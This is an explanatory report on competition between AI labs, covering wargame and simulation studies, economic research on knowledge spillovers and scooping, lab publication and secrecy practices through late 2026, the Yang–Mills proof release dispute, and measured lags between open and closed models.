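Role-playing games give players more freedom. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu trying to build extremely powerful AI. The game's three senior facilitators looked back on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

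In their account, theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Companies usually raced, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often deceived one another even after reaching one.

These are the facilitators' recollections, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count how often each event happened. The game is also designed to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players who know this may race and steal because that seems to be the point of the game. The games are useful for finding possibilities that a model has left out, such as a government using force to stop a rival from deploying its AI, but they cannot show how likely those possibilities are.

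Some researchers now use AI models as the players, which makes it cheap to run many races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven models in races with two to five players and compared them with published data on human players. The models chose between safe and risky development, much as in Fernández Domingos and Han's races. Models that could recite the rules were sometimes poor at keeping track of the race or calculating what a choice was worth. Giving them the correct arithmetic or changing the format of their answers could change how they played under the same rules. A model that takes a reckless risk in such a race may therefore have miscalculated, in which case its choice is not evidence of how a lab's managers respond to competition.

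## Measured spillovers in other industries and in science

Economists have used the records of drug companies and scientists to measure knowledge spillovers between rivals. Unlike the volunteers in those experiments, who raced for small sums towards goals they knew they could reach, these rivals compete for much more and often don't know whether there is anything to find.

Spillovers are hard to identify because rivals often do similar things for other reasons. If two firms expand their battery research in the same year, one may have learned something from the other, or both may expect people to buy more electric cars. Most of the studies below therefore rely on an event, such as a tax change or a new law, that changed what only some firms did or knew.

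### What rivals gain and lose from one another's research

A firm's research can help firms that use similar technology and hurt firms that sell similar products. These are often the same firms, so a simple comparison shows only the combined effect. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated the two effects using records that follow American firms over time. They measured how close firms were in technology by the kinds of patents they held, and how close they were in the market by what they sold. A maker of jet engines and a maker of power-station turbines, for example, would be close in technology but have different customers.

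They then used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research. A state tax credit makes research cheaper for some firms, for reasons unrelated to their rivals' discoveries. If firms with similar technology but no new tax credit then do better, the subsidized firms' extra research is the likely cause.

The gains from other firms' knowledge were much larger than the losses from their competition. Society's return on research was at least twice that of the firm that paid for it, which supports Arrow's view that private firms invest too little in it. Smaller firms benefited others less because more of them worked in technological niches.

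A firm that pays for research may care more about what its rivals gain from it than about what society gains. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) studied 800,000 scientific papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015, along with the patents that cited them. Firms did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Both kinds of citation became more common over the period, but citations by rivals grew faster. Arora and colleagues think this may be connected with the shift in company budgets from research to development.

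These findings are compatible with Bloom and colleagues' results, because a spillover can be good for society and still give the firm that produced it a reason to do less research. Patent citations are a crude measure of use, though. An inventor may cite a paper without having learned much from it, and a firm that learns a lot but keeps its own invention secret leaves no citation.

Publishing a finding may also do little by itself to help companies innovate. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that companies responded little or not at all to advances in public science alone, but became more inventive when they could draw on university-trained people. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity, a company's ability to recognize and use outside knowledge. It also suggests that knowledge spreads better through people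 than through papers, which studies of job mobility test more directly.

### Learning from a rival's failure

A rival's failed project is good news for a firm because it removes a competitor, but bad news if the firm's own project depends on the same science. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which effect is stronger among drug companies. He used data on clinical projects from 1997 to 2014 and focused on phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe. He compared how often companies ended their own trials with and without news that a rival had dropped a project, allowing for the usual life cycle of a trial.

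| The rival's failed drug | Effect on the rate at which a company ends its own project |
|---|---|
| Same market, same technology | More than doubles |
| Different market, same technology | Rises by 18% |
| Same market, different technology | No change on average |

If a project had a 5% chance of ending in a given quarter, the failure of a similar drug for the same disease would raise that chance to more than 10%. Losing a competitor that used a different technology encouraged companies to continue only when they had few competitors to begin with. Companies with drugs in the last stage of trials reacted less to every kind of news.

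Two drugs that work the same way could also fail at about the same time because both are ineffective, without either company learning from the other. Krieger repeated the analysis with projects that were less likely to have failed on their own and found similar results. He estimates that without this learning, companies would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 quarters in total, or 3.7% more, so rivals' failures redirected over $2 billion of research spending.

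These informational spillovers also give companies a reason to enter a crowded field. Krieger's results suggest that companies test riskier drugs when more rivals are working on the same technology, because they can learn from a rival's failure and stop before they have spent the whole budget.

Drug companies can learn this way because their trials are fairly visible, unlike AI labs' failed training runs.

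Some successful research projects create larger spillovers than others. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, linked drug candidates to molecularly similar drugs that companies developed later. Novel candidates were more likely than small variations on existing drugs to inspire later successes. A company that develops a novel candidate therefore creates larger spillovers, but it also has a harder time judging that candidate because there is less to compare it with.

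### Earlier publication, secrecy and restricted access

A 1999 law, the American Inventors Protection Act, made American patent applications public about a year and a half earlier than before. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2023) measured the effect by comparing American patents with "twin" European patents, which the law did not affect. After the change, later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. Overlap fell between very similar patents and rose between distantly related ones. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. This is probably because inventors who could see a rival's work earlier stopped duplicating it and found more uses for it elsewhere.

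Companies also spent more on research. The law mattered most in fields where the patent office was slow, since inventions there would otherwise have stayed secret longest. Hegde and colleagues found that companies raised their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay in granting patents.

Inventors under the 1999 law could still get a patent, so rivals could read about an invention without being free to use it. This may be why the result looks like the opposite of the two-step race, in which a leak makes both firms slow down. Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024) point out in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* that early publication can even help the inventor, because it establishes sooner who was first.

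During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, covering inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The inventors could neither get a patent nor disclose their work. The office lifted the great majority of the orders when the war ended.

The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. But Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and that this lasted until at least 1960. The orders also made the inventions harder to sell and slowed others' work building on them. Because each order both imposed secrecy and withheld a patent, it's hard to say how much of the damage came from secrecy alone.

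The race to sequence the human genome allows a cleaner comparison. Celera, the private company whose entry made the public project speed up, restricted the use of each gene it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project resequenced it. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development on Celera's genes by 20% to 30%. The effect outlasted the restrictions, perhaps because scientists who had started on other genes kept working on those.

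Williams compares what happened with what would have happened if the genes Celera sequenced had always been public. But Celera might not have sequenced them if it could not have charged for access. Her estimate therefore measures the harm from the restrictions and does not show whether Celera's entry was good for science overall.

Academic researchers who wanted to use certain genetically engineered mice also faced restrictions, until the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements for easier access in the late 1990s. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that used these mice with research that used mice the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research using the covered mice increased significantly. New researchers entered the field, and most of the growth came from work on a wider range of questions. Scientists did not create fewer new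 kinds of mice, even though others could now use them more easily.

In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, by contrast, openness reduced both the amount of work and the variety of approaches. This is probably because the programmers all had the same problem to solve, whereas scientists can use a mouse to study many different questions. A published AI training method could have either effect, depending on whether labs use it to compete on the same benchmark or to build different things.

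### What scooped scientists lose

Economic models of races usually assume that the loser gets nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which hides it until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload structures of the same protein while both are still hidden, neither can have copied the other's. Hill and Stein count the team whose structure becomes public first as the winner.

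Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races among the projects of 1999 to 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before the Leiden team, and the structure became public two months before Leiden's. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

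On average, scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. They were a fifth less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. About 88% of winning papers were published, and the rate for scooped papers was 2.6 percentage points lower. Most of the citation gap came from editors' choices, since it shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Papers released within a month of each other did equally well, but a scooped paper released eight months after the winner received about half as many citations.

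Winners had slightly stronger track records than losers, which would bias an uncorrected comparison. Hill and Stein adjusted for this, and their estimates barely changed.

Credit also depended on how well known the teams were. A well-known team that scooped an obscure one received 65% of the citations, but an obscure team that scooped a well-known one received only 46%. Over the next five years, the other work of newcomers who were scooped received 34% fewer citations than that of newcomers on winning teams, compared with 16% fewer for experienced scientists.

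Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely and how costly they thought scooping was.

| | Scientists' average estimate | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by being scooped | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the chance of being scooped by the share of citations lost gives a rough idea of how much scientists exaggerate the danger. Their survey answers imply an expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations, while the database implies about 0.6%. Only 9% of the scientists invited answered the survey, and those who worry about scooping may have been more likely to reply, but the gap is very large. Scientists who overestimate the danger by this much would be more secretive and hurry more than the real penalty justifies.

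Some teams had collected data but not yet finished when they learned that a rival had won. They took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams scooped after uploading. They also included more structures in their papers, and more of them used a technique that solves a new structure using a similar known one. The winner's publication thus gave them technical help, which is a direct knowledge spillover. Still, they received 28% fewer citations than the winners. Teams that gave up before uploading don't appear in the database, so it cannot be used to count how many quit because a rival won.

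Researchers who lose a race may keep less of the credit in other fields. Hill and Stein suggest that a second result is worth more in an experimental science, where it confirms the first, than in pure mathematics, the field of the 2026 scooping dispute. A second proof of a theorem adds little certainty if the first is correct, though it may contain new ideas.

### Racing and the quality of the work

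In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein asked whether competition makes scientists careless. The Protein Data Bank records objective measures of the quality of protein structures, such as how much detail the experimental data resolve. Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew before starting to predict how many citations each protein would attract, and treated this prediction as a measure of the protein's importance. Proteins near the top of this scale were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Scientists finished the structures of the top proteins over two months faster, and these structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

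Important proteins might also be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to solve and release a wide range of structures. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they had less reason to care about being first. They spent slightly longer on important proteins, whereas other scientists spent less time on them. After subtracting one pattern from the other, the effect of competition is about four months less work on the most important proteins and quality that is 0.4 standard deviations lower. Adjusting for protein size made little difference.

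A survey experiment supports this. Hill and Stein asked some structural biologists to imagine that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project, and others to imagine that probably nobody was. Those who imagined a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Researchers in every other field surveyed also said they would finish sooner with a rival.

However, the biologists with an imaginary rival planned only slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments and reviewing their analysis. They may have been reluctant to admit cutting corners, or people who rush may do every step less carefully instead of skipping some.

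Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually means starting again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 per structure. They count repeated structures as a result of racing, though scientists would have redone some of them anyway as equipment improved.

### From proteins and patents to AI labs

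AI research is cumulative, like research on genes and mice, so access to one lab's findings probably increases what others do with them. But AI research moves faster. Disclosing inventions a year and a half earlier was a large change for patent holders, while open AI models trail closed ones by only about four months. A rule that made labs publish their methods 18 months after discovering them would have little effect if rivals had already found those methods or replaced them with others. Hegde, Williams and Murray and their colleagues could reasonably count more follow-on research as a benefit, but in Gan's model faster research on AI capabilities makes a catastrophe more likely.

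Racing also seems likely to lower quality among AI labs, since researchers in many fields say they would hurry if they had a rival. The effect could matter more in AI, because biologists can redo a poor protein structure for $120,000, but a lab that rushes its safety tests may not be able to undo the resulting harm, especially after it has released open weights.

The leading AI labs are few and compete for the same customers. Averages over many firms, such as Bloom and colleagues' twofold return, are a poor guide to how these labs behave because they include pairs of firms that share technology but not customers. Arora and colleagues' finding that firms do less research when rivals use it may be a better guide. Nobody can test this on the labs with the same methods, because there are so few labs that one lab's decision could change the average.

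Computing costs also limit which labs can use a leaked method. A biologist can use a rival's published structure almost for free, but a lab that hears about a better way to train large models still needs the chips to use it. Leaked methods should therefore help the best-funded rivals most. Open weights are an exception, because the developer has already paid for the training run.

AI labs rely much less on patents than drug companies do. A lab that publishes a method without a patent lets everyone use it, so the rise in research spending after the 1999 law is weak evidence about what would happen if governments made AI labs publish. The wartime secrecy orders are also an imperfect parallel, because a lab can keep its methods secret and still sell the model. These studies also get much of their data from patents, and counts of patent citations would miss most of the knowledge that passes between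 AI labs.

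## What AI labs publish and what they keep secret

A lab that finds a better way to train a model generally has to either publish the method or keep it secret. In the 2010s, labs usually published. In late 2026, the leading American labs still publish a lot about what their models can do and how they tested them for safety, but little about how they built them.

### From the transformer to GPT-4

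In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. Anyone could use it, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models (the T stands for transformer).

Google's openness was normal at the time. When OpenAI started in 2015, its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. The company then gradually became less open. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, saying that people might misuse it. In 2020 it described GPT-3's size and training data in a long paper, but sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 is about 100 pages long but leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

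OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders can rarely tell which reason motivates a lab, because either could lead it to withhold the same information. In this case, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the bigger reason, though he expected safety to matter more later.

### The embargo at Google DeepMind

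In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the report, adds that investors had worried about Google losing its early lead to OpenAI.

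DeepMind also held back papers that showed Google's models doing worse than others, and papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither kind would have given a rival a useful training method. If the report is right, outsiders get information about Google's models late, and that information is skewed in Google's favor.

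Labs can also publish less because they do less of the research they used to publish. Two DeepMind researchers won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. By July 2026 Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

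### Counting papers and scoring companies

The share of AI papers that companies fund or co-write grew over the long run but fell in the early 2020s. Companies funded 0.6% of AI papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author rose overall between 2014 and 2024, but fell noticeably after a peak between 2018 and 2021.

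By contrast, companies posted more preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for a conference or journal. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number written entirely by company staff roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 and grew by another 20% in 2025. Academic output grew even faster, so companies could write more papers and still have a shrinking share. They may also have moved from conferences to quicker outlets.

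These counts don't measure what labs withhold, and a lab could publish hundreds of papers while keeping back the few that its rivals most want. The conference data contain a hint of such selective publication. Since 2018, industry papers have documented their experiments more fully than academic ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests, as one explanation, that the industry papers still being published are essentially academic work.

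*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about their training data and computing power. The 13 companies formed three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest, according to Stanford University (2025).

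The fall in transparency scores is somewhat hard to interpret because the compilers changed the questions and added new companies in 2025. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, and Mistral's also dropped, although both companies are known for open weights.

Four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they built their models, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may insist on knowing what went into a product. Companies such as IBM also risk less by disclosing this, because few rivals are trying to copy their models.

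### Where the labs stand in late 2026

The table gives a rough picture of current practice. Individual models differ, and the entries are judgements, not scores.

| | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Test scores, and customers can try it | Test scores, and anyone can run the open models |
| Safety tests | Long reports | Usually much less |
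| Trained weights | None from Anthropic, smaller models from the other two | Many of their main models |
| Size and design | Rarely | Usually, since open weights reveal them |
| Training method | Selected papers, sometimes late | Varies, with detailed reports from DeepSeek |
| Training data | Little | Little |

Safety reports, which many labs call system cards, come out with a new model. They describe tests of its abilities, attempts to make it misbehave and sometimes the work of outside evaluators. They seldom give the model's size, training data or the computing power used to train it. A rival therefore learns what is possible and which dangers to look for, but not how to build the model.

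Open developers can publish much more than closed ones. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives the number of parameters, the design, and the number of chip-hours in the final training run, but it does not list the texts used for training. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, did not release the weights of its largest model, Qwen3-Max, when it launched the model in September 2025.

### Why a company gives knowledge away

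Recruiting is probably the most common motive for publishing. Researchers build their reputations on papers, and a lab that forbids them to publish has to offer them something else. Publishing also impresses investors and customers, who cannot easily judge a lab's work for themselves.

Another motive for releasing a model is to set a standard. If outside programmers build their tools around one company's model, that company benefits from their improvements. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument for Meta's Llama models in an open letter in July 2024, comparing them to the free operating system Linux. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them did not reduce its revenue. The free models undercut companies that depend on selling access. A firm that is behind, or that earns its money elsewhere, can weaken a leader by giving away a similar product.

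The incentives change when a lab catches up or starts to sell its models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

A rough calculation shows why a lab might stop publishing as its sales grow, or publish only after a delay. Suppose secrecy about a new method is worth $30 million a month at first, and this value halves every two months as rivals find the method themselves. Publishing at once would cost the lab about $87 million. If the paper would bring in $20 million worth of recruits and prestige, the lab keeps the method secret. After six months, the remaining secrecy is worth only about $11 million, so the lab publishes if the delayed paper would still bring in more than that.

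In 2017, when nobody sold chatbots, the same secret might have been worth $1 million a month, or $3 million in all, so a lab would have published it immediately. These figures are invented, but the comparison fits both Google's openness in 2017 and its embargo in 2025. Rivals may gain little from a paper published six months late, since open models usually catch up with closed ones sooner than that.

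### What the law makes labs publish

Until recently, labs disclosed safety information because they had promised to, which made it easy to disclose late. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges by delaying the report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises legal requirements. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

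Neither law makes a lab publish its training methods, and SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. The laws therefore mostly require openness about safety, which is the least worrying kind of openness in models of AI races. SB 53 also covers AI models that a lab uses only internally. The largest developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but these summaries are not public.

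### Models that only the lab can use

In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said these abilities would take "several months" to reach public chatbots, according to The Independent's *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that the company did not reveal the model's design, training data or cost per problem.

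The same thing happened on a larger scale at the start of August 2026, when OpenAI published solutions by an internal version of its next major model, Astra, to ten long-open math problems. It released 249 pages of mathematics along with proofs that a computer can check, but not yet the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

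In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model that it had started training on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes a description of the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". By 23 September the model had solved more than 100 major problems, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026).

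OpenAI could give these proofs away because it does not sell proofs. The proofs advertise its model and reveal very little about how to train one. For rivals they are mostly an informational spillover, because they show what a model can do several months before anyone outside OpenAI can test it. Comparing the models on sale is therefore an unreliable way to measure one lab's lead over another, since each lab may have a better model that it has not released.

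Mathematicians who want to use the strongest models depend on the labs for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that gives some researchers access, Infobae reports, but no institution in Romania, for example, can apply. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, told Infobae's source that open models cannot replace the labs' models because they are not as good. Since September, OpenAI has had an outside group of mathematicians to advise it on releasing results, but not on the pace of its internal progress, according to Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026).

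### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to reserve more and more of the strongest coding and research systems for their own use. Half of those who gave a clear answer about the release of models that can speed up AI research expected labs to keep them internal, but six thought it would depend on things like company culture and government intervention.

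Besides the fear of helping competitors, people in ten interviews cited a shortage of chips as a reason for labs to keep models to themselves, since a chip that is serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former lab researcher thought that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case a lab would earn more by using the model internally than by selling it.

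Some arguments for release are also about money. A startup founder pointed out that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing sales to do it. Others said that labs know little about most industries, so they gain by selling their models to companies that know more. The idea that governments would step in came up in seven interviews, and one lab researcher expected the FBI to raid a lab that kept such a system to itself.

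So far labs have kept their best models private for months while selling slightly weaker ones. It is unclear from the interviews whether this will last. A single researcher identified the themes, and Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

A case from late 2026 gives some support to the three researchers who doubted that labs could keep an advantage through secrecy, though the case involves a mathematical proof rather than a training method.

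### The Yang–Mills proof

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it can be constructed rigorously, and that it has a mass gap, which rules out massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that the theory exists.

On the same day as its Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, and released the model's output for both. It kept the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof private, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI had given each result to a team of outside "shepherds" to check it, explain it, trace the earlier work behind it and decide how to release it, according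 to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). The Yang–Mills team was a committee of five physicists led by David Gross.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders had |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | The model produces the proof | Nothing |
| 16 October | OpenAI finishes a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step | Nothing |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the result | The news |
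| 10 November | The committee releases the Lean version | About a million lines of code |
| 25 November | The committee releases everything else | The written proof |

In a statement quoted by the physics blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI said it had waited for the Lean version because the work was so long and complex. The committee took responsibility for the delay that followed. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defended checking the material first. A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people have to decide whether the theorem it proves is the one the lab announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was a little too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the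 earlier work the construction relies on.

Their critics objected that the public had heard the claim but could not examine it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* argues that a month of secrecy protected OpenAI's more misleading statements. For example, OpenAI had announced "a unified completion of the Standard Model", but the text turned out to describe a theory without the Higgs field, an essential part of that model. The blog also disputes that the proof meets the Millennium problem's definition of existence. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee had judged that it did.

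The committee made a good case for checking a proof before releasing it, but the same reasoning applies to announcing it. If OpenAI had said nothing until 25 November, nobody would have had to take its word. Douglas and colleagues conceded a related point, that a group should not set its own policy on delay. They released the remaining material before they had finished assessing it, and promised to delay no more releases before physicists had discussed the matter openly.

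Even when a lab publishes a full proof, readers may not be able to follow it. OpenAI released a written proof and Lean code on the day it announced its Navier–Stokes solution. Hindustan Times reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the two did not match, though Hansen thought the code did contain a solution. OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs.

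The partial release of the Yang–Mills proof did not keep its content secret for long. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the Lean code coming out, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations and publishing them. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Ethan Sussman had a rival effort under way before the announcement. They had been posting their work publicly and said they had their own existence proof, tens of thousands of pages long, which nobody had checked.

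## How quickly rival AI labs catch up

Outsiders cannot see most of the knowledge that passes between AI labs, but they can see how long a rival takes to match a new model. This lag is only a rough measure of how fast knowledge spreads, because the rival may have made the same discoveries independently and because the lag is normally measured only from the model's release.

### Measuring the lag

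The usual way to measure how far one lab trails another is to score both labs' models on the same tests and find when the leader first reached the follower's current score. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the time since then the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. It is harder to estimate because it requires a forecast.

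Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on it. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, scoring 153.5 on 18 November 2025. The lag would have kept growing after Kimi's release until a better open model came out.

Epoch repeated this calculation for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that open models were four months behind on average. It counted an open model as matching an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. A cruder check gives a lag of nearly seven months, because open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the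 first reasoning models.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four months to the 14 months Chinese models took to pass GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open when Epoch made this estimate, so this comparison mostly involves the same companies as the one between open and closed models. The two averages differ partly because they cover different periods and use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

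The leading American labs overtake one another within weeks or months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in Epoch's scores 15 weeks later. OpenAI regained a narrow lead 23 days after that. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored within a point of each other, and Google passed both two weeks later. These differences are smaller than the margins of error, so the scores show that the labs are close but don't reliably show which one is ahead.

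### One model, five different lags

Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model for *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested its hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The blogger yaroslavvb used an index from the company Artificial Analysis in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

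| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, from UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability, from CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks, from UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

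The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag between models more than the method used to calculate it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading models in April 2026 by its developer's own figures, but eight months behind according to CAISI (2026). V4 scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, about as well as the best American models, but scores this close to the maximum cannot show which model is ahead. On a public programming benchmark, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private one that CAISI built, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

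Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, and this seems to make open models in general look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which is a good safeguard against cherry-picking. But it is an American agency measuring America's competitors, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap CAISI finds is widening, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has held fairly steady.

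Percentages can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is, and no fixed rule converts them into months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September 2026, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure comes from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

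It is unclear whether the lag is now growing. UK AISI's range for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware suggests Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. These figures probably understate the gap between the labs themselves, because American labs hold models back for longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds a personal estimate of two months for this.

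### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also said results improved with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each answer. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 83% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 13%.

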